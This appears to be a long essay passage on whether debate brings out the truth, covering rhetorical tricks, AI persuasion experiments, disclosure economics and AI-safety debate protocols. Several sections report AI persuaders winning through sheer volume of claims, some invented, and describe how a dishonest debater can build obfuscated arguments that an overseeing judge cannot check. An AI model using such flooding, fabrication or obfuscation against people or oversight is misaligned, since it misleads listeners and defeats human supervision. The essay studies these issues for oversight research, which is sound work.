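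Scott proposes a stricter format, in which one side speaks for ten minutes on a single narrow topic, the other replies for five and the first responds for two. The sides then swap roles for the next topic. With the timings above, the first speech could contain 60 claims and the reply only 7 rebuttals. The shorter reply would make the problem worse, so any benefit has to come from the narrow topic. A speaker who must stick to radiometric dating will soon run out of separate claims, and one explanation may answer several that share a mistake. In *Confronting Creationism*, Scott (2004) also recommends written debates, which give both sides unlimited time and let them cite references.

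Another remedy would be for the judge to choose at random which claims the second speaker must answer. Suppose the judge picks ten of the 42 claims and all ten are false. If half of the 42 were true, this would happen only about once in 4,000 tries, so the judge has good reason to distrust the remaining 32. If the second speaker picks the ten, the judge learns much less, because the second speaker will pick the weakest.

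### Volume in text conversations

Hackenburg's earlier study of AI persuaders found that the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than anything else. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Online participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows the average shift compared with people who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

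| Persuader | Shift in attitude (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of entrants to a persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, they led the selected laypeople by only 1.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

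The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters then made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

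When the AI had to roughly match the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

This is good evidence that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write, but not quite proof that the number of claims was responsible, because the limit also made the AI slower and its explanations shorter, and participants enjoyed talking to it less. But their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell the most, by about 12 points each. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion.

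None of this shows that the claims were false. The number of accurate claims also predicted persuasion, accounting for 75 per cent of the variation, though the total number of claims predicted it better. Worryingly, participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

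Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why making more claims persuades more people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, or listeners may take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. A listener persuaded in the first or second way could be responding rationally, at least if the claims are true and the listener takes into account that the speaker chose which ones to present. A listener who responds only to the length of the list would be just as persuaded by an equally long list of false claims.

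Like the earlier AI conversations, these conversations had no opponent. In a judged debate, a rule that treats unanswered arguments as conceded could make volume count for even more. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a debate judge usually decides soon after the last speech, before the effects have had months to fade.

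### Moving the burden of proof

A judge has to name a winner even when neither side proves its case. The side that loses in this situation has the burden of proof. In policy debate, that side is normally the affirmative team, because a judge who hears no good reason for the plan votes against it.

The negative team can therefore win by making everything seem uncertain. The speaker in *The Wild World of Policy Debate* used to do this with the problem of induction, arguing that we can predict a plan's effects only by assuming that the future will resemble the past, and that our only evidence for this assumption is that it worked in the past. The negative team would conclude that nobody can know whether the plan will work, so the judge should reject it. The affirmative team can reply in one sentence that if nobody can predict anything, nobody can predict that rejecting the plan will turn out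 better.

Schopenhauer describes a simpler version, in which a speaker refutes an opponent's bad proof of a true claim, then declares the claim itself refuted. His example is the ontological argument, which tries to derive God's existence from the concept of God. Refuting it would not show that God doesn't exist. But a judge who has just watched a successful refutation may not check whether the speaker refuted the claim or only the proof.

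It is often reasonable to put the burden of proof on the side whose claim starts out less probable. Scott advises scientists who insist on debating creationists to ask whether creation science meets the standards of a science, instead of defending evolution. This is a good debating tactic, but scientists can also justify it with the published evidence for evolution. A creationist who made the same demand of biology would be ignoring that evidence.

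Organisers can help by telling judges beforehand how sure they need to be. Lack of proof is a poor reason to reject many policies. A plan that costs £2 million and has a 40 per cent chance of saving £10 million will probably fail, but its expected saving is £4 million, so it may still be worth trying.

### Redefining the question

A debater who can't win on the original question may be able to change it. In policy debate, one way is to argue about what standard the judge should use to pick a winner. After the affirmative team has spent eight minutes explaining why its plan would do good, the negative team may argue that the judge should vote for whichever team "best dismantles global capitalism". If the judge agrees, most of the affirmative's speech becomes irrelevant. *The Wild World of Policy Debate* attributes this partly to the instruction that judges should approach a round as blank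 slates, which leaves them to choose between the standards the debaters offer.

In everyday arguments the change of subject is usually less elaborate. Schopenhauer once praised China for awarding public offices by competitive examination instead of by birth. His opponent, who was losing, brought up the beating of offenders in China and then the Chinese fondness for tea. The listeners would have heard several complaints about China and might easily have forgotten that none concerned examinations.

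A speaker can also name something in a way that assumes the point in dispute. In a debate over whether a detention is justified, one side can call it "placing in safe custody" and the other "throwing into prison". Schopenhauer considered this the most common trick of all. It goes further than framing effects such as describing the same odds in two ways, which don't assume either side's conclusion.

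But a debater is sometimes right to change the question. Aristotle gives the example of asking whether a group of things is good or bad when some are good and some bad. Either answer would be wrong, so the honest response is to split the question. The debater should be able to explain why the original question can't be answered as it stands, and the opponent should get time to reply.

Some competitions forbid teams to define a motion so that the other side has nothing left to argue. If a team changes the question during the debate, its opponents can explain why the new question is the wrong one and then why the team would lose on it anyway, although this takes time. Audiences can also learn to resist changes of subject. Aristotle remarks that these worked less well in his day than they used to, because people had begun to ask what they had to do with the original question.

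### Ambiguity and deliberate vagueness

When a word has two meanings, a speaker can prove something about one and claim to have proved it about the other. Aristotle gives the example "What needs to be is good; evils need to be; so evils are good." "Needs to be" means "is desirable" in the first premise and "is inevitable" in the second. The argument is silly when read slowly, but in a fast exchange listeners may not check that the meaning has stayed the same.

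Schopenhauer thought that ambiguity deceives people best when the two meanings are close. In his example, he had argued that an insult can't damage a man's true honour, which depends only on what he does. His opponent replied that a false accusation of fraud damages a tradesman's honour. That is true if honour means a good reputation, but Schopenhauer was attacking the code under which a gentleman had to answer an insult with a worse one or a duel.

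Most ambiguity is innocent, since ordinary words have several meanings and nobody can define them all. When asked, an honest speaker will say which meaning was intended. Aristotle advises distinguishing the meanings as soon as an ambiguous question comes up. Someone who waits until the opponent has reached the conclusion will seem to be evading a refutation.

Policy debaters also use vagueness, because they want the judge to understand their argument but would rather their opponents didn't. The former debater in *The Wild World of Policy Debate* recalls opening with grand, obscure language and explaining in a later speech, when it was too late for the other team to answer, that it had meant something simple. The rules allow new arguments only in the opening speeches, which should protect teams from late surprises, but they allowed this explanation because the argument was technically not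 new. A better rule would count an argument as made only once the speaker has stated it clearly enough for an opponent to answer.

### Retreating to a safer claim

Suppose a speaker says that meditation cures depression. When someone asks for evidence, he says he only means that meditating makes some people feel better, and asks who could deny that. Once the challenge is over, he goes back to saying that it cures depression.

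The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this retreat from a bold claim to a safer one the motte and bailey, after a type of medieval castle. People want to live in the bailey, a courtyard that is hard to defend. When attacked, they retreat to the motte, a mound with a cramped but safe tower. Schopenhauer had already described the same move. In his example, a man says that the peace of 1814 restored independence to all the German towns of the Hanseatic League, a medieval trading alliance. When someone objects that Danzig lost its independence, he replies that he said German towns, and Danzig was in Poland.

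A speaker challenged on a bold claim can defend a safer one instead. This technique depends on listeners remembering that he survived the challenge but forgetting which claim he defended. Suppose the bold claim is that meditation cures depression, and the safe claim, which follows from it, is that meditation makes some people feel better. A listener gives the bold claim a probability of 0.10 and the safe claim 0.95. If the speaker then proves the safe claim beyond doubt, the bold claim's probability rises only to 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, so he has won the exchange but given almost no support to the claim he wanted people to believe.

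Narrowing a claim in response to a good objection is also what a reasonable person should do. An honest speaker gives up the bold claim, preferably aloud, and doesn't return to it. An opponent can ask which of the two claims the speaker is defending and hold the speaker to the answer, and a judge can write down the original wording and decide on that. It can be unfair to accuse a group of retreating, though, because one campaigner may have made the bold claim while another has only ever made the safe one.

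### Displays of confidence

When a debater's questions have produced no useful answers, Schopenhauer recommends the shameless trick of announcing the conclusion in triumph, as if the answers had proved it. He thinks this may well work if the opponent is shy and the speaker has plenty of impudence and a good voice. Learned language can have the same effect. He tells of a French priest who didn't want to pave the street in front of his house, as other citizens had to. The priest quoted a Latin saying he called biblical, *paveant illi, ego non pavebo*. It means "let them be afraid, I shall not be afraid", but the verb sounds like the French for "to pave", and the officials let him off.

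Listeners rely on confidence because they often can't judge the argument themselves and hope that the speaker can. This is sensible if the speaker is well calibrated, meaning more likely to be right when more confident. If a mechanic says "it's definitely the clutch" only when she has good reason to be sure, her confidence is useful evidence for the customer. Debaters with assigned sides have to sound sure whichever side they are given, so their confidence isn't evidence that they are right.

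It isn't clear how much confident wording persuades people by itself. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders and still persuaded people more. But it also hedged less, and the conversations were written, so a good voice couldn't help. In the earlier experiments with logic puzzles, arguments usually mattered more than confidence, but the listeners could check the answer.

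Manner may matter more on a stage. Scientific American (2024) described Gish's method as talking fast and with confidence, and Scott advises scientists to be nice on television because "affect is often more important than content". Speakers can be pleasant whether or not they are right, but announcing a proof that doesn't exist is deceptive. A judge can discount both by reading a transcript instead of watching the speeches. An opponent can ask the confident speaker to repeat the step that supposedly proved the conclusion.

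### Speaking last

Speaking last gives debaters an advantage even if they argue honestly, because they can answer everything the other side has said without facing a reply. The judge has heard only one set of arguments criticized, but may compare the two as if both had been tested equally.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of speaking second. Four language models debated 145 moral and other subjective questions, with a weaker model as judge. In each of the three rounds of a sequential debate, the second debater could read the first debater's argument before writing its own. Each pair of models held 290 such debates, and in five of the six pairs the second debater won significantly more often than chance. The exception was the pair with the strongest and weakest debaters, perhaps because the stronger model usually won from either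 position.

Order may not explain the whole difference. Before each sequential debate, one model chose its side after reading an invented description of the judge, and it often chose a side that went against its earlier view. The models were also less persuasive when they argued against their earlier views. If the model that chose its side usually spoke first, this would have added to the second debater's advantage. The order of speeches may also affect a language model's judgments differently from a person's when the questions have no agreed answer.

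Carro and colleagues also ran simultaneous debates, in which both models wrote each turn without seeing what the other was writing. This let them show the judge the same arguments in both orders. In a sequential debate, the second speaker's replies would no longer make sense if the order were swapped. However, in a simultaneous debate neither side can reply to a new argument until the next round, and neither can reply to arguments made in the final round.

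Human debates need other remedies, since two people can't usefully talk at once. In policy debate, the affirmative team speaks first and last, which partly makes up for having the burden of proof. The ban on new arguments in the closing speeches limits what it can do with the last word. A tournament can also have each team speak last equally often, which evens out the advantage over many rounds but doesn't make the verdict in any one round more trustworthy.

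## When competition between advocates should bring out the truth

An alert opponent can defeat many of these techniques. Courts and parliaments rely on the larger hope that two biased speakers will together tell the judge everything that matters. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when this should happen, and in the simplest case the judge needs only one speaker.

### Why sellers reveal bad news

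Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth £3,000, £6,000 or £9,000. The seller has an inspector's certificate that states the value. He can show it or withhold it, but he can't alter it. The buyer pays whatever she expects the car to be worth.

If no seller showed his certificate, the buyer would pay the average, £6,000. The owner of a £9,000 car would then do better by showing his. Once he does, a seller who stays silent must have a car worth £3,000 or £6,000, so the buyer offers him £4,500. That gives the owner of a £6,000 car a reason to show his certificate too. Only owners of £3,000 cars then stay silent, so the buyer can infer what their cars are worth. Economists call this unravelling.

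Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who has any number of facts about a product and can withhold them but not misreport them. A salesman can always disclose everything, so he never earns less than he would under full disclosure. A buyer who draws the right conclusions from silence does not overpay on average, so salesmen on average earn no more than they would under full disclosure. Since none of them earns less, each earns exactly what full disclosure would earn him.

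The buyer has to know that the seller is hiding something. Milgrom notes that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Suppose instead that half of all sellers have no certificate, whatever their car is worth. The owner of a £3,000 car can now hide his certificate and pass for one of them. Three quarters of the sellers who show no certificate don't have one, and their cars are worth £6,000 on average. The other quarter are hiding certificates for £3,000 cars, so the buyer offers £5,250. She is still right on average, but she overpays by £2,250 for each car whose certificate is hidden. A debate judge is usually in the same position, because the judge can't know what evidence a debater found and left out.

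### What an opponent adds

Unravelling also fails if the buyer is naive and treats silence as uninformative. She would then pay £6,000 to any silent seller, and the owners of £3,000 cars would keep quiet. But suppose her brother, who is lending her the money and wants a low price, also has a copy of the certificate. The seller shows it if the car is worth £9,000, and the brother shows it if the car is worth £3,000. If the car is worth £6,000, neither of them has to, because she already believes the right figure. She pays the right price in every case without having to think about anyone's motives.

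This works because any mistake by the buyer hurts one of the two, and that person can prove her wrong. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for background knowledge and strategic thinking. Competition is not generally enough by itself when the judge is unsophisticated or ill-informed, and a sophisticated, well-informed judge may not need it. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise one of Milgrom and Roberts's conditions for all the information to be revealed, which is that whatever the truth is, at least one speaker must want the judge to know it.

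One advantage of assigning debaters to opposite sides is that they can't both gain from hiding the same fact, since anything that hurts one helps the other. Two car dealers who sell the same model, by contrast, may both keep quiet about a problem with its gearbox, because the truth would hurt them both.

### What the result depends on

The evidence has to be hard to forge. If the seller and the brother can both print certificates, the seller will show one for £9,000 and the brother one for £3,000 whatever the car is worth, so the buyer will learn nothing. Similarly, the AI persuaders that were free to invent evidence about conspiracy theories were about as persuasive when arguing for the false side as for the true one.

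Both sides also need access to the evidence. If the brother has no copy of the certificate, a naive buyer pays £6,000 for a £3,000 car, however much the brother objects. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which competition makes things worse because each side can reveal facts only about itself. Two companies each sell a drug that works for one patient in five. Half the patients always buy whichever drug seems more likely to work for them, and the other half buy it only if its chance of working is above 50 per cent. Each company decides in advance whether to tell every patient if its own drug will work for them.

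If neither company tells patients whether its drug will help them, each sells to 25 per cent of patients. If only one does, its share falls to 20 per cent and its rival's rises to 40, because patients who learn that the first drug won't help them may try the other. If both do, each sells to 34 per cent. So each company does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, and patients learn nothing. If the companies agreed to maximise their joint sales, they would tell patients everything. The problem also disappears if each company can reveal how well its rival's drug works, as a debater can reveal an opponent's weaknesses.

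A time limit also restricts how much competition can reveal. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A careful buyer allows for this, as the sceptical listener did with the three studies chosen from ten, but she still learns less than the salesman knows. An opponent with the same time limit adds a few facts that favour the other side, but the judge still doesn't see the rest.

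Finally, the judge has to be able to follow the arguments. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no speaker can drown out another's information by sending many useless messages. A debater who makes 42 claims in seven minutes does this, and the judge may miss an opponent's good reply among them.

### Getting more from a short debate

When time is short, the rules for judging can make up for some of the missing evidence. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked which rules give a judge the best chance of reaching the right conclusion when two informed debaters disagree and the judge can hear only some of their arguments.

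A small example shows what such rules can do. Five inspectors have each found a bridge safe or unsafe, and the judge wants to know what most of them found. The 32 possible combinations of findings are equally likely. The debaters know all five findings and can prove any of them, but the judge has time to hear only two.

Suppose one debater, who wants the bridge declared safe, presents both findings. If the judge accepts any two favourable findings, the debater wins wrongly whenever exactly two inspectors found the bridge safe, which happens in 10 of the 32 cases. The judge can do better by dividing the inspectors into a group of three and a group of two beforehand, and accepting two favourable findings only if they come from the same group. If at least three findings are favourable, two of them must come from the same group, so a debater who is right always wins. A debater with only two favourable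 findings wins in four of the 10 cases. No rule for a single speaker makes fewer than four mistakes.

Now let one debater present a finding and the opponent answer with another. The judge again hears two findings, but decides beforehand which answers count:

| Inspector who found the bridge safe | Opponent wins by showing that this inspector found it unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
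| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

This leaves three mistakes in the 32 cases, so replacing half of the first debater's evidence with an opponent's reply makes the verdict slightly more accurate. The reply helps because the judge also learns from the replies the opponent can't make. If the first debater cites inspector 2 and the opponent has no valid answer, the judge can infer that inspectors 3 and 5 also found the bridge safe.

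People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 people which of several cities would make the most persuasive counterargument to a point about Bangkok, and half chose Manila. When they replaced Bangkok with Amsterdam for another 62 people, 78 per cent chose Brussels. A debater who answers a point about Bangkok with one about Brussels may seem to be admitting that nearby cities don't support his case.

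In real debates, people rarely know exactly which replies will count, and a judge can't easily list them in advance for a motion about, say, immigration. Short exchanges can also be biased. Spiegler's *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias* models debates over several issues and finds that arguments against an option affect the outcome more than arguments for one. The status quo can win even when there are arguments against both it and a comprehensive reform.

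### Why partisans may search harder

The cases so far assume that the speakers already have the evidence, but in practice somebody has to find it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that two partisans may do this better than one neutral investigator. Their model assumes that an employer can't see how hard anyone works and can link pay only to the final decision.

Suppose a town can widen a road, close it to cars or leave it alone. Evidence for widening and evidence for closing require separate searches, each of which takes £1,000 worth of effort and succeeds with probability 0.4. If both searches succeed, the evidence cancels out and the town leaves the road alone, as it would if neither had succeeded.

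The town can't pay a neutral investigator for leaving the road alone, because he could earn that money by doing nothing, so it pays him a bonus only if it widens or closes the road. One search gives him a 0.40 chance of the bonus. A second search raises that chance by only 0.08, to 0.48, because he is paid only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search is therefore worth £1,000 of effort only if the bonus is at least £12,500. At that bonus, he earns £6,000 on average for £2,000 of effort. If each search succeeded more than half the time, the second one would lower his chance of being paid, and he wouldn't make it for any bonus.

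Now suppose the town hires one advocate for widening and another for closing, and pays each only if it does what he recommends. If both search, each has a 0.24 chance of winning, because he wins only if his search succeeds and his opponent's fails. A bonus of about £4,167 is enough to make each of them search. The town gets the same two searches for an average of £2,000.

The example assumes that the investigator reports everything he finds. If he could hide evidence, he would look harder, but whenever he found evidence for both sides, he would hide the evidence for one of them to earn his bonus. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, the general result is that opposed advocates either produce more information than a single unbiased agent or cost less.

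In *Partisan Advocates*, Kim (2014) found that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents, even when the employer can pay for the evidence itself, whatever the decision. This helps to explain why policy debaters will spend a year researching a question that nobody would pay them to study neutrally. It is not a reason to trust either debater alone, because the town needs both searches.

### Deciding a hard question by checking one step

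A judge who has all the evidence may still not have time to check a long argument. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI debaters could reduce such an argument to a single disputed step. They gave the example of counting prime numbers.

There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500, and the judge can't count them. The rules make her say how many are in the lower and upper halves of the range. If her two figures add up to 78,500, at least one of them is wrong. Bob, her opponent, points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds she is making a claim about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge can therefore reject Alice's false total by doing some addition and checking one number. If she had told the truth, Bob could not have found a wrong half.

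Irving and colleagues state the idea in terms of computational complexity, which classifies problems by the time or memory they take to solve. Their judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. This judge can decide any problem in the class NP by checking a proof from a single adviser. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE includes perfect play in games such as Go with a limit on the number of moves, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

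In the debates that Irving and colleagues propose, unlike in competitive debate, nobody has an assigned side, so both debaters may give the same answer. A debater can also win by refuting just one of an opponent's points, so a speaker who makes 42 claims gives the opponent 42 chances to win. In policy debate, by contrast, judges may treat every unanswered point as conceded. Letting one refutation decide the debate works less well when a speaker combines many weak pieces of evidence, because one bad item may hardly affect the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the speaker has overstated it.

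The scheme depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. People may reject a true step because they already believe the opposite, or accept a false one because they don't understand its terms. The judge sees only one line of argument, so a mistake about the last step can decide the whole debate. The mathematics also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob could tell which half was wrong only because he could count the primes in each half himself.

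### Errors that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested these ideas with human debaters and judges, and improved the rules as the dishonest side found ways around them. For example, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement, so that it can't later change what it meant. The opponent could question the copy, which would have no record of the debate after that point. This would deal with the retreat from a bold claim to a safer one, because the copy would have no basis for choosing the version that helps its side.

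They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. In these, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain an error, but neither can find it. For instance, a quick test can show that a large number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none can split this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but to say which, he may have to find a factor, and no known method does that quickly for a large enough number.

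Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard and so expect the honest debater not to find the error. But they found the same pattern in physics, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. One way to do this is to choose a claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about a 50 per cent chance of being true anyway. The debater argues for the claim, uses it to support the answer, and then repeats the process with other claims. Each claim sounds reasonable, and the debater may not know which are false, but if ten such claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand.

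The judge can't reject every long argument in which the opponent fails to find an error, because honest arguments can look the same. Suppose an honest argument and an obfuscated one each have a thousand steps, and the obfuscated one has a single error. In both cases, one debater says the steps are probably all correct and the other says one is probably wrong. If the judge checks a random step, that step will always be correct in the honest argument and will be correct 999 times in 1,000 in the obfuscated one. Finding a correct step therefore favors the honest argument by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.001.

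Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would probably reveal an error when the conclusion is false. This requires either that the argument is short or that many steps would have to be wrong to make the conclusion false. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. An expert may have good reason to be 90 per cent sure of something without being able to write out a case that a layperson could check step by step.

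### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against a dishonest one who uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can check, and the written argument may be far too long.

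Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what the opponent has to do. Alice, the prover, still breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to say which one is false. He gives a probability for each, and Alice picks one and says whether his figure is too high or too low. The debate then moves to that claim, which Alice breaks down again, until they reach one that the judge can decide. In the last round, Alice's reward is:

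reward = s × (v − p)

Here p is Bob's probability, v is 1 if the judge accepts the claim and 0 if not, and s is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice wins. In earlier rounds, Bob's own estimates for the smaller claims replace the judge's decision, so he loses points if Alice catches him contradicting himself.

Suppose Alice says that a large number has no factors and divides the possible factors into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. Bob knows from the quick test that she is wrong, so he gives her overall answer a probability of 0 and each range a 0.9 probability of being empty. His estimates are consistent because one range contains a factor and he doesn't know which. If Alice doesn't know either, saying that his estimate for a range is "too low" wins her 0.1 nine times in ten and loses her 0.9 the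 tenth time, for an average of 0. But if all ten ranges were empty and Alice knew it, she would win 0.1 every time.

This rules out some true arguments. If a proof has a hundred steps, all necessary and correct, Bob can give each step a probability of 0.99, suppose that exactly one is wrong, and so give the conclusion a probability of 0. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.01 out on each step, so Alice has very little to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable: if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. The hundred-step proof has a ρ of 100. By contrast, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. The claim that most studies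 find the drug works therefore has a ρ of only 4, however many studies there are.

The main theorem has two parts. First, for an argument with d levels of smaller claims, an honest prover who knows the answer to every claim and has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. Second, for every prover there is an estimator, using not too much more computing power, who limits the prover's average payoff to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Provers therefore earn more by being right. The second part holds even for unstable and obfuscated arguments, so instability leads the protocol to reject some true conclusions. The July 2026 version of the theorem corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability.

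The theorem concerns averages, so the verdict on a particular question can still be wrong. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but uses the true answers to construct it, so training would have to find one another way. Each extra claim per level multiplies the bound on the estimator's computation by at least eight, so Alice can split an argument into only a few parts at a time. The rewards are also small, and with a ρ of 4 and five levels, training would need on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful signal. Most human debates would be hard to fit into this form. For example, nobody has broken an immigration policy down into claims that a judge can check.

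### When debaters dislike changing their minds

All these models have a judge. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, by Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), looks instead at two people who argue to improve their own beliefs but dislike revising them. Each debater's payoff is:

u = w × v − d

Here v is the number of true beliefs the debater ends with, d is the number of times they changed their mind about a proposition, and w is the weight they put on truth. With a w of 2, gaining one true belief is worth two changes of mind but not three. The penalty for changing one's mind could resemble the embarrassment of backing down in public, although the model has no audience or reputations.

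In the basic version, the debaters disagree about three propositions, which makes eight possible combinations of beliefs. An argument of the form "p, therefore q" rules out every combination in which p is true and q is false. Anyone who held one of those moves to the nearest remaining combination. Valid arguments never rule out the true combination, so each argument can help both debaters by leaving fewer false ones.

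The most productive strategies force at least one debater to change position with every argument, unless all of that debater's beliefs are already true. A debater can do this by arguing from things he believes to a conclusion he rejects. This helps the pair but takes effort, so he would often prefer his partner to do it. When both debaters put little weight on truth, the most accurate equilibrium is usually one in which they refuse to debate, and on average half their beliefs are true. When they put a lot of weight on truth and the debate is short, both argue boldly. In longer debates, one may argue boldly while the other uses a gentler strategy and benefits from the first one's effort.

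In a narrow range between low and high weights on the truth, caring more about the truth makes the pair less accurate. No pair of fixed strategies is stable in this range, as in rock-paper-scissors, so each debater has to choose between strategies at random. Each must choose them in proportions that give the other debater no reason to prefer one strategy to another, since otherwise the other would stop randomizing.

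A simplified calculation shows why this backfires. Suppose that Anna must change her mind twice to engage seriously, and that she gains one true belief if Ben argues helpfully, which he does with probability h. If she values a true belief w times as much as she dislikes changing her mind once, engaging is worth w × h − 2 to her, and she is indifferent when h = 2/w. Ben must therefore help half the time when w is 4, but only a quarter of the time when w is 8. If he helped more often, she would always engage, and he could leave the work to her. The same applies to Anna when Ben cares more about the truth, so each ends up helping the other less.

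Handfield and colleagues found this drop in accuracy even though they assumed that the debaters would settle on the most accurate equilibrium. But the drop depends on people randomising in exactly the right proportions, which real debaters may not do, and a stronger concern for truth did not cause it over most of the range. Mistakes are probably a more common reason to avoid debate. When the model allowed invalid arguments that could rule out the truth, refusing to debate became the best choice over a much wider range. Debaters with assigned sides avoid what they would lose by changing their minds, because the rules leave that to the judge.

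## How often judges reach the right answer after a debate

Theorists can prove that two opposed speakers will lead an ideal judge to the truth under certain conditions. Researchers test real judges by counting their correct verdicts on questions whose answers the researchers already know, such as why a character in a story left home. Without a known answer, they couldn't tell whether a judge had been persuaded by the better argument or by smoother delivery.

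### Debate, consultancy and unaided judgement

In most of these experiments, researchers choose a question with a right answer and a tempting wrong one, and assign a well-informed debater to argue for each. A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

A judge who scores 80 per cent after a debate may have known most of the answers beforehand, so the score alone doesn't show whether he learned anything from it. Researchers therefore also measure how well judges answer without the debate, either by asking other judges the question alone or by asking the same judge before and after.

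Researchers also compare debate with consultancy to test whether having an opponent matters. In consultancy, a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer, and the judge can usually ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this to deciding whether to accept a single AI model's answer. The likeness is loose, because researchers usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore score 50 per cent, but would score 90 per cent with an assistant that was right nine times in ten. Debate may beat consultancy only because this kind of consultant is so unhelpful, so comparing debate with unaided judgement is more informative.

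### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In an early study from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate hard reading-comprehension questions for one or two rounds. The judges could skim the passage for 90 seconds. The debates did not make them significantly more accurate.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had debaters, mostly students on New York University's debate team, argue about science-fiction stories that were hidden from the judge. Debaters could support their claims with short quotations, which the software marked as genuine, and each debate ran until the judge had heard enough. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies, although the average debate revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story.

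Opponents seem to have helped mainly by bringing out evidence. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got the key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In a debate, an opponent can quote that evidence, but in 46 per cent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer failed to use something important. Judges also made mistakes, missing a clear argument in 38 per cent of these debates and stopping after a single round in 25 per cent.

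When GPT-4 argued in place of the students, judges were right 78 per cent of the time after a debate and 80 per cent after a consultancy, so debate no longer did better. This was partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stronger AI debaters on the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 60 per cent without help. AI judges were right 76, 54 and 48 per cent of the time, respectively.

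Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, for example by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Persuasive skill helped the judge only when an equally skilled opponent argued back. These debates also met two conditions from the used-car example: both speakers had all the evidence, and neither could pass off a forged quotation as genuine.

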